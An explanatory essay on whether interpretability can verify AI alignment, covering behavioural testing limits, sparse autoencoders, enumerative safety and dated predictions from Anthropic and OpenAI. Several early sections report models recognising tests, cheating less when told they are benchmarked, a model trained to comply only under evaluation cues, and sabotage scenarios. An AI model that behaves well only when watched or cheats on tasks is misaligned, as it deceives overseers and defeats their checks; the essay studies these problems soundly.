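# Deadlines and advance predictions set by interpretability researchers for verifying AI alignment

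## What interpretability is meant to verify, and what makes a prediction about it checkable

Interpretability is AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The field exists because developers design only the training process, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network does its tasks well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and almost always do.

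Researchers hope to use interpretability to check alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, including when nobody is watching. Several researchers and companies have predicted how far this checking would get, and some have set deadlines. To judge these predictions, a reader needs to know why ordinary testing might not be enough, what the tools for looking inside a model do, and how finding problems differs from showing that there are none.

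### Why passing a test may not settle the matter

Testers usually judge a model by its behaviour. They give it tasks and read its outputs, along with any reasoning it writes down. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a careful test of this kind in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, act as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another language model played the human users and simulated the outputs of the software tools. Each scenario gave the assistant chances to do safety research badly on purpose, for example while producing training data meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts for sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these, and every transcript they reviewed was a false alarm.

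The institute found no sabotage. It acknowledged that it might miss a model prone to sabotage, since such a model might act only when highly confident that it would go undetected, or wait for a trigger.

Part of the difficulty is ordinary sampling. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the standard 95% confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about one in a thousand, which at a million conversations a day is a thousand failures a day. More tests lower the bound, but it holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, and a model that can tell tests from real use breaks that assumption.

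Models can often tell when they are being tested. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of the institute's cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues had worked hard to make the simulation realistic, and the models could hardly distinguish it from genuine work on everyday coding tasks. But they still could on the sabotage scenarios when asked. This may be unavoidable, because the situations that matter most for safety rarely arise in real use, so the task itself reveals that it is a test.

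Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the worry in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let θ be a hypothesis about what a model is really like, and let P_θ be the probability distribution it implies over everything the testers can observe. The tests verify θ only if no rival hypothesis θ′ gives the same distribution. Suppose θ is "always behaves well" and θ′ is "behaves well whenever something suggests a test". If every test contains such a hint, then P_θ = P_θ′. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses then stay the same however many tests the model passes. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its input contained explicit signs of evaluation. Its compliance was less reliable when the same intent was only implicit.

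How well behavioural testing works depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. If a model misses one test in a hundred and misbehaves each time it does, its chance of getting through 300 tests without being caught is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. Behavioural testing works quite well against such a model, but it fails against one that recognises nearly every test or refrains from misbehaving whenever it is unsure. Santos-Grueiro claims that behavioural tests do bound what a model does under test conditions, but that going further would require information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

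There is some evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. In November 2026 peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to the top of a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and the author calls it very tentative.

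Testers also cannot just discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognition that it is in a test) and did not always say so. The company's alignment researchers picked case studies in which the model had voiced no such suspicion, but Anthropic said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. By November, the company was estimating evaluation awareness from internal readouts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites its figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts, and complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026)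 says that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in its text, and gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to present-day safety work.

### What there is to look at inside

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, and some neurons in the image models of the 2010s did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. When Anthropic went on to study language models, most neurons turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

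A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. The pair of activations is (1, 0) when the text is about dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) when it is in French, and (−0.5, −0.87) when it is about money. Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron is involved in all three concepts, and a reading of −0.5 on it alone could mean French or money, but the direction of the whole pair is unambiguous. The test for a concept multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's arrow and adds the results. A text about dogs scores 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, so counting only positive scores gives the right answer. A French text about dogs produces the sum of two arrows, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for dogs, 0.5 for French and about −1 for money, so the rule still works. But a French text about dogs and money produces (0, 0), and none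 of the three concepts can be detected. The method works only because most concepts are absent from most texts.

Interpretability researchers call a direction that stands for one concept a "feature". The toy example supplied the directions, but in a real model nobody knows them in advance. The main tool for finding them has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. Given (0.5, 0.87) from the toy example, a good one would return "dogs, 1; French, 1". Amodei reports that this method found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the method had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

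Once researchers have found a direction, they can also change a model's activations along it, which they call steering. Adding (2, 0) to the toy activations would make the network behave as though the text had mentioned dogs. Anthropic steered a model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This is easy, but the result can mislead. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to start mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts and the steps they compute. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he illustrates the problem with an image model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next detects dog heads. A probe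 on the earlier layer will find a "dog head detector" because those features together predict a dog head very well, although the layer may not contain one. Similarly, a probe for deception could detect something that merely tends to accompany deception in the training examples.

When used for verification, a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for and could supply examples of. A dictionary of features can reveal something nobody expected, but researchers must then work out what each feature means and test that interpretation. The dictionary may also omit a feature that matters.

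### Some problems, most problems, no problems

A researcher who says that interpretability will "detect misalignment" might be promising any of three things, and the distance between them is large.

The most modest goal is to find some problems. One confirmed case is enough to meet it, even if the tools miss other problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can contribute to a discovery, but it doesn't show how often they would fail.

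A claim to find most problems can't be checked without an estimate of how many problems there are. Ten problems found might be ten out of twelve or ten out of two hundred. Researchers can plant a known number of flaws, but the result then applies to planted flaws, which may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. They can also estimate the total with a method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 20 problems and a second, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are on the first team's list, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and the teams have together found 25 of them. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for both teams to find, and a problem that the model conceals is likely to be hard for everybody to find.

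False alarms also matter at this level. If one answer in ten thousand is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones. A detector that catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would catch 99 of those 100, but it would also flag 9,999 honest answers. Only about one in a hundred flagged answers would be deceptive, and whether that counts as reliable detection depends on who has to review them.

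The hardest claim to verify is that no problem exists. Olah notes that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", while machine learning normally deals in averages. An ordinary evaluation estimates the fraction of inputs in some collection on which a model deceives. The safety claim is that the model deceives on no possible input, including inputs unlike any in the collection, and a single exception refutes it. Olah hoped that a complete set of features would give researchers something finite to go through, an idea known as enumerative safety, though he called this hope vague and highly speculative.

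Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that the field will find a reliable way to detect deceptive AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks anyone who has found no deceptive mechanism, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" and whether understanding 99% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. One reader replied that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out the rest, where the deception might be. Nanda answered that what researchers now call understanding is too loose for this. The exact values in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that no label covers, and many parts that make sense individually may combine to do something unforeseen. Another reader objected that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part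 of a model it was meant to explain.

Nanda's broader complaint is that people hold behavioural tests to a standard of proof that they forget to apply to interpretability. That seems right, but it doesn't make the internal evidence worthless. Two checks that each miss one problem in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent, though researchers would need to show that they are.

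Developers themselves do not claim to have proved that their models are aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment the company has not noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this argument on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment. The report lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

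### Kinds of statement, and four questions to ask of them

Statements about the future of research also differ in what would count against them. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen. Events can prove it wrong, but a single failure doesn't refute a forecast given a probability of 70%, which can only be scored fairly alongside others like it. A goal is what the speaker is aiming for. A team may sensibly aim for something it gives a one-in-three chance, so a missed goal doesn't by itself show that the team believed something false. A commitment is a promise, and whoever breaks it owes somebody an explanation. An aspiration is a hope with no deadline, so there is never a point at which it has failed.

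In English, "will" can express any of the first three, which causes a lot of confusion. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* avoids this confusion in an example from outside interpretability. The company wrote "We will establish" a method for finding ways around some of its safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It said that a report comparing the two sets of findings would show whether it had met the goal. Readers can tell the aim from the expectation because the company listed the method as a goal and separately stated that it had "moderate confidence" of success.

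A statement is easier to check if it specifies exactly what will be achieved, at what threshold, by what date, and who will judge. The following two invented statements serve as examples.

The vague one: "In the next few years, interpretability should let us understand whether our most advanced models can be trusted."

A precise prediction would be that by 30 June 2031, a research team's auditors, reading activations but no outputs, will name the flaw in at least 16 of 20 models that an outside laboratory has secretly trained to have one, and will report a flaw in at most 2 of 20 models without one. The laboratory would hold the answer key and publish the score.

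| Question | Vague statement | Precise statement |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly? | "Understand" could mean anything from reading one feature to ruling out deception | Name a planted flaw from activations alone |
| At what threshold? | None | 16 of 20 found, at most 2 false reports in 20 |
| By what date? | "The next few years", with no last day | 30 June 2031 |
| Who judges? | Nobody named, so in practice the speaker | An outside laboratory with the answer key |

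The vague statement can hardly be proven wrong, because almost any published result could count as a step in "understanding". The word "should" is also ambiguous, since it could express either an expectation or a hope.

The precise statement can be shown to be false on a known day, whether or not the speaker agrees, but people can still dispute what counts as a correct answer. If the key lists the flaw as "hides errors in users' code in order to please them" and the auditors write "flatters users", the laboratory has to decide whether they named it. The sample is also small, since sixteen successes out of twenty are compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. And because the statement covers only planted flaws, auditors could meet it in full without knowing what share of a model's natural problems they would catch, let alone whether a given model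 has none. The vague speaker was at least talking about trust in the most advanced models, which is what people want to know about, and the other statement is precise largely because it leaves that subject out.

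## Anthropic's hope of listing every feature in a model

Researchers at Anthropic proposed enumerative safety, which means checking a complete list of a model's features to show that the model will never do some particular harmful thing. They set no date for it and hedged the idea heavily, but they later published figures that show how far they got.

### A by-product of research on superposition

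The idea of listing every feature first appeared in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), although the paper was mainly about something else. The researchers trained very small networks on invented data so that they knew the features in advance. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers, each counted as a feature. When most of the numbers were present at once, each neuron handled one feature and the network ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, more neurons handled several features, until all of them did.

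Elhage and colleagues were interested in superposition largely because they wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. "Today, it's unclear how one might show this," they wrote, but they thought a promising tool would be the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". That would be easy in a network without superposition, at least where each neuron is a feature, because anybody can go through the neurons one at a time. Superposition means the features can't be listed this way. But someone who obtained the list another way could use it to convert the network's activations into those of a larger network with one feature per neuron. The researchers therefore treated listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem. They credit Nelson Elhage with recognising the potential importance of "enumerative safety",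 and Dario Amodei with articulating it further.

Anthropic's researchers saw two main ways to list every feature, which could also be combined. Developers could train models without superposition, or they could leave a model as it was and work out afterwards which directions were features. The researchers expected the second approach to be a major engineering challenge. Nobody would know how many features to look for, and for a large model they would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which they might have to break down into something a thousand or more times larger.

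Olah restated the idea in May 2023 as a "north star" for the team's research. He described everything in his essay as "almost definitionally extremely speculative and uncertain", and said that this direction in particular had "a significant chance of not working". He gave no date or intermediate targets, so the idea was an aspiration and can't fairly be called a broken promise or a failed forecast. The target was unusually exact, though, because "every feature" leaves no threshold to dispute, provided somebody can tell when the list is complete.

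### How a finite list could cover every input

A claim that a model never deceives anyone covers too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs a thousand tokens long, or about 10^4,699. But they all go through the same network, which has a fixed number of parts. If researchers can turn a claim about every input into a claim about every part, they could in principle finish checking it.

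Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues gave more than a sketch of how this would go. Filled in, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find a set of features and show that it is complete, so that whatever the model computes on any input, it computes with features from that set.
2. They work out what each feature represents and mark all the ones that have to do with deceiving people.
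3. They trace the circuits, meaning the connections through which some features activate others and eventually determine the model's output.
4. They show that the marked features play no part in the circuits that decide what the model tells its users.
5. A deliberately deceptive answer would need a marked feature in one of those circuits. Since there is none, no input can produce such an answer, including inputs that nobody has ever tried.

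Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote that their aim isn't quite to show that a model has no features for deception, because they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can follow a novel about a con man, for example, needs some notion of a con. The argument has to rely on circuits because what matters is whether that notion influences the model's own behaviour.

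In an imaginary customer-service model, researchers have found four features: "customer wants a refund", "shop owes a refund", "someone in a story is lying", and "refuse", which makes the model turn the customer down. Of the other three, only the two refund features connect to "refuse", and they activate it only when the customer wants a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Researchers can examine those two connections and conclude that the model will never refuse a refund while "shop owes a refund" is active, whatever the customer types. But if they overlooked a fifth feature, "customer seems unlikely to complain", that can also activate "refuse", their conclusion would be false even though they were right about both connections.

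A complete list of features would not be enough if their labels were wrong. Researchers usually check a label for specificity, meaning that the concept is present in the texts on which the feature is active. Enumerative safety also depends on sensitivity, meaning that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. If "shop owes a refund" responds to only half of the cases in which the shop owes one, the conclusion about refusals covers only half of the customers. Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers first have to find texts that contain the concept without using the feature to look for them. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, describes an attempt by three of the company's researchers, who had a Claude model search 160,000 snippets of text for four concepts whose features the team had already labelled. The Golden Gate Bridge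 turned up too rarely to test. For the other three concepts, the researchers found that the features did not perfectly match the concepts, and saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

Somebody would also have to read the list. At a minute per entry, a billion features would take one person more than 8,000 working years. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, such as one for each word in each language, so that researchers could understand a huge list as they would a well-organised database. The alternative was to have AI systems read it. Olah thought that might prove necessary but was uneasy about it, since the purpose of the list is to find out whether AI systems can be trusted.

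### One layer and 512 neurons

The first idea that Anthropic's researchers abandoned was training models without superposition. Elhage and colleagues had thought that such models were probably possible and mainly doubted whether they would perform well. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still responded to a mixture of things.

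They explain why with a small calculation. A single neuron can be on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training favours it. The expectation of 2022 was therefore correct as worded but of little use, because models without superposition lacked the single-meaning neurons that researchers had wanted them for.

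That left the attempt to find features after training. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a set of activations **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … ,

where each **d** is the direction of one feature, each *f* is a number showing how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. The formula rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It contains no term for whether a person can understand the features, or for whether they are the ones that the model actually uses.

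The team tried this on about the simplest language model they did not already understand, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature in it was interpretable, and that its features explained a "non-trivial portion" of the layer.

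Also in October 2023, Olah said that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". This is closer to a forecast than anything in the essay about the north star. It implies that researchers had found the right method and still needed the effort and money to apply it to bigger models. Olah gave no date or threshold, so the closest test is whether the method worked on a commercial model, and at the time there was serious worry that it would not.

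There was reason to doubt the remark even then. People working on an engineering problem can usually tell whether their machine works, but Bricken and colleagues had spent a good deal of time looking for a metric for judging whether the autoencoder was working and had found nothing satisfactory.

### Thirty-four million entries

Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) successfully applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the network. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Before the paper appeared, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's results would include.

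| Entries in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The third dictionary was eight times as large as the second but had only a little over four times as many live features. The team expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and from these the dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Variance is a squared quantity, and the square root of 0.35 is about 0.59, so the typical error could be more than half as large as an activation's typical distance from the average. Some of this error may be noise, but Templeton and colleagues mention that another researcher had found "interesting effects" on removing it from a model,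 which suggests that it isn't all noise.

To see how complete its dictionaries were, the team checked them for concepts that Sonnet certainly had. Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many areas. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The dictionaries tended to lack features for concepts that rarely appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The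 largest dictionary, with 12 million live features, should therefore have features for about half of the concepts that appear a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Researchers should expect to need about a billion live features to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

This is a problem for a safety argument because the features that matter most may be rare. A model might misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, and that trigger might almost never occur in ordinary text. The training text for the Sonnet dictionaries also contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude. However, Templeton and colleagues found that their features responded to pictures of the things they represented, even though the dictionaries had been trained only on text. A feature for security flaws in code also responded to both flawed code and general discussion of such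 flaws. If this holds widely, a dictionary trained on discussions of dangerous behaviour might also detect instances of it, though Templeton and colleagues called these observations very preliminary.

The team did not believe they had found "anywhere near 'all the features'" even in the one layer they examined, and thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had, and wrote that this "won't be tenable" without much more efficient methods. They also had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all.

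Olah was right that the method would work on a large model, but it's harder to agree that the remaining work was primarily engineering. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the true objective was still unclear, and that the quantity they optimised was only a stand-in for interpretability. They could study very precisely how to lower that quantity without knowing whether this brought them closer to that objective.

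### The dark matter

In the July 2024 notes, Olah tried to estimate how many features were missing. He put the number found in Sonnet at 13 million. These included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about where particular streets crossed. He reckoned that there must be at least a hundred such places for each neighbourhood, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as had been found, and probably more.

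Olah called these rare features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. He thought they might be the great majority of features, and that without a breakthrough it might be "effectively impossible" to find any that were rarer than a certain level. Far more efficient methods seemed conceivable to him but very uncertain. He had not given up on learning about the rare features indirectly, as astronomers do with dark matter. But this is still very bad news for enumerative safety, which requires a list of every feature, because researchers can't list features they know about only indirectly.

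A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, which fits Amodei's guess of a billion or more concepts in even a small model. His count of over 30 million features gave a share of about 3%, but it appears to include every entry in the largest dictionary, including dead ones. With 12 million live features, the share is 1.2%. The true share may well be lower, since Sonnet is a medium-sized model and presumably has more concepts than a small one. Amodei called the share "only a small fraction".

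Templeton and colleagues say that the compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. They also reason that if the autoencoder needs some fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Together, these imply that compute rises with the square of the number of features. A billion features is about 83 times 12 million, and 83 squared is about 6,900, so with the methods of 2024 a complete dictionary for a single layer might have needed several thousand times as much compute as the one they made. This is a crude estimate, and in the team's own experiments the best number of training steps grew somewhat more slowly than the number of features, which would lower it.

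The 1.2% figure also understates how useful the dictionary was. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their results may be related to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a billion concepts followed this pattern exactly, the 12 million most common would make up about 79% of all occurrences. A dictionary could lack nearly 99% of the concepts and still have an entry for most of what comes up in ordinary text. That is a good reason to build one, but a dictionary with those gaps doesn't help much in showing that a model will never do something.

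### Whether there is a list to complete

All of this assumes that a definite list exists and that researchers have had the resources to find only the beginning of it. There may be no such list, or researchers might have all of it and still not know what a model does. Much of the evidence for these doubts comes from Anthropic's own papers.

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries. It split into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. If features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, their number depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose, and "all the features" has no fixed meaning. Not all the added features come from splitting, since the two larger dictionaries also had a group of features about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

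A safety argument about a feature may still hold when a larger dictionary splits that feature into several. The eleven San Francisco features pointed in similar directions to the original and had related meanings, so someone who had judged the original harmless could probably judge all eleven harmless too. That inference would be riskier for dishonesty, because one feature for lying might cover both the lies of villains in a novel and the model's own false statements, and only a finer dictionary would separate them. Templeton and colleagues had not seen a case where splitting misled them, but they warned that some results might change if a dictionary grouped the finer concepts related to AI or dishonesty differently.

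Researchers also have no settled definition of a feature, which makes it harder to list them all. Elhage and colleagues proposed that something is a feature if a large enough network would give it a neuron of its own. They admitted that this definition was unhelpful in the much more common case where researchers had only guessed at a feature or had seen it only in superposition. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model.

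Some features may not be separate items. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it has a continuous range of times, and a list with an entry for each point would be infinite. Olah discussed this problem in the July 2024 notes but was not very worried by it, because researchers could treat the whole range as a single feature with several dimensions and most of their methods would need little change. He cared more about whether representations are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the arrows representing two features add up when both are present, and that a feature's arrow gets longer without changing its meaning when the feature is present more strongly. If that turned out to be false, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board".

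A list of features may also fail to show what the features do together. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could represent New York City without having a feature for it. Their dictionary may therefore still capture a concept that has no entry of its own, and some of the missing London boroughs might be there as combinations. But a model could also represent a harmful plan as a combination of features that each look harmless alone. Twelve million features make about 72 trillion pairs, and up to several hundred features can be active at once.

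Elhage and colleagues can answer that they proposed to examine the circuits that features take part in, not to judge features one at a time. If a model assembles a plan from innocent parts, it must do so somewhere in its connections. That seems right, but it means that verification depends mostly on understanding circuits, where researchers had made less progress than in listing features. Templeton and colleagues believed that many features were spread over several layers, which a dictionary for one layer can't fully sort out. They also expected to find superposition in attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. And they were increasingly worried that connections that exist only as a side effect of packing so many features together could be mistaken for part of a circuit.

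In July 2024 Olah identified five problems that remained after researchers had made very significant progress on superposition. After those would come the "final challenge", which was to "actually understand the neural network". He was still fairly optimistic. Hardly anyone had worked on these problems, and they did not all block one another, so different people could work on them at the same time.

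A dictionary that was perhaps 1% complete still helped Templeton and colleagues correct a false statement by Sonnet. They told the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its context, and it wrote that it had forgotten. Among the features active just before this answer, they noticed one that represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held that feature at twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget. But they remarked that they might not have predicted the feature's role, and someone searching a list of labels for deception could easily have passed over "internal conflicts". Google DeepMind's interpretability team later reported negative results on whether dictionaries do such work better than simpler tools.

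### What Bowman's checklist kept

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal view of what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to do for the arrival of very powerful AI to go well. One item was to get interpretability "to the point of making strong assurances". Bowman kept what he called "our north-star enumerative safety goal", but described it as "roughly, proving that a model has some property". This is looser than the original idea of listing every feature, because it doesn't mention features and a proof by any other method would satisfy it.

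Bowman expected Anthropic to eventually need safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe under certain circumstances. He thought major successes in interpretability that fell short of the north star would probably still provide some of the strongest evidence in these reports. He did not say what would count as a major success.

Bowman did not count on having a complete list of features. He called the best-case outcome for mechanistic interpretability "unlikely" and planned to use other evidence instead. For instance, he expected Anthropic to show that safeguards would not fail on rare but important inputs mainly by having experts try to defeat them and by running automated behavioural tests. This is a sensible way to plan for an unlikely outcome, but it leaves out the universal claim that was the reason for wanting a complete list. Experts can show that a safeguard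 survived their attempts to defeat it, but listing every feature was supposed to provide stronger evidence than that.

*The Checklist* sets no date for any of this, but it places the work on interpretability in a first period, before AI could replace people in every job they can do remotely. Bowman assumed that AI of that kind, if possible at all, would probably arrive "this decade". Interpretability therefore had a deadline of sorts, which depended on how fast AI advanced. "Nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic," Bowman wrote, adding that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of the major points.

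Bowman returned to the question in a strategy essay published on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2025. He wrote that developers would ideally understand alignment well enough to be confident that a model was aligned when their methods appeared to have worked. He thought they were unlikely to understand it that well in time, and even less likely to know if they did.

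## The deadlines set at OpenAI and Goodfire

Bowman gave no date for when interpretability would provide strong assurances. In 2023, OpenAI had set a deadline for solving a larger problem, partly through interpretability. In 2025, the head of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability research, named the year in which researchers would fully figure out neural networks.

### Four years to align superintelligence

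Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new research team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which puts the deadline in early July 2027. By superintelligence they meant AI much smarter than people, and they believed it could arrive within the decade. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem, spread over those four years.

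The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then give it vast amounts of compute to work out how to align more powerful systems. This AI researcher would itself have to be aligned, so the team would train it using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. To check the result, the team would automate the search for problematic behaviour and for "problematic internals", calling the latter automated interpretability. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

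This was a more modest job for interpretability than the one Anthropic's researchers had imagined. The search of the internals had to find problems that the behavioural search missed, but it did not require a complete list of features. Leike and Sutskever had good reason to want a second search, because they thought future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training. The exercise with misaligned models would also have produced something like a score, since whoever trains such a model knows what is wrong with it.

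OpenAI set a clear deadline but was less clear about what had to happen by then. It didn't list the "core technical challenges", and elsewhere in the same announcement it wrote of solving the whole problem of steering and controlling AI much smarter than people. Unusually, it did specify who would judge success, writing in a footnote that solving the problem included "providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". A method that worked but left most experts doubtful would therefore not count. But the community has no procedure for deciding that it is convinced, and OpenAI did not say how many experts could remain doubtful.

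Leike and Sutskever called this an "incredibly ambitious goal" and did not guarantee success, but they were optimistic that a concerted effort could achieve it. The compute pledge was a commitment, but it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had ten times as much, the pledge would come to 2% of the total.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Two months before the announcement, OpenAI had published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an attempt at automated interpretability. In the accompanying paper, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Nick Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

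In this method, GPT-4 first receives passages of text marked with how strongly one neuron responded to each token, and writes a short explanation such as "words to do with cars". It then receives only that explanation and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token. Finally, a program scores the explanation by comparing these predictions with the neuron's real activations, where 1 is a perfect match. The process is automated, so researchers can repeat it for every neuron in a model.

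OpenAI did so for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers acknowledged that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. Most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting, and it failed to explain many that were. The method also worked worse on larger models. But the average score rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and rose again when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations. OpenAI was betting that explanations would improve faster than models became harder to explain.

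Even a high score shows only that an explanation fits the text on which a neuron is active, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to full stops, which might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The first was whether the neuron responded to all the texts that referred to the concept in the explanation and to no others. The second was whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

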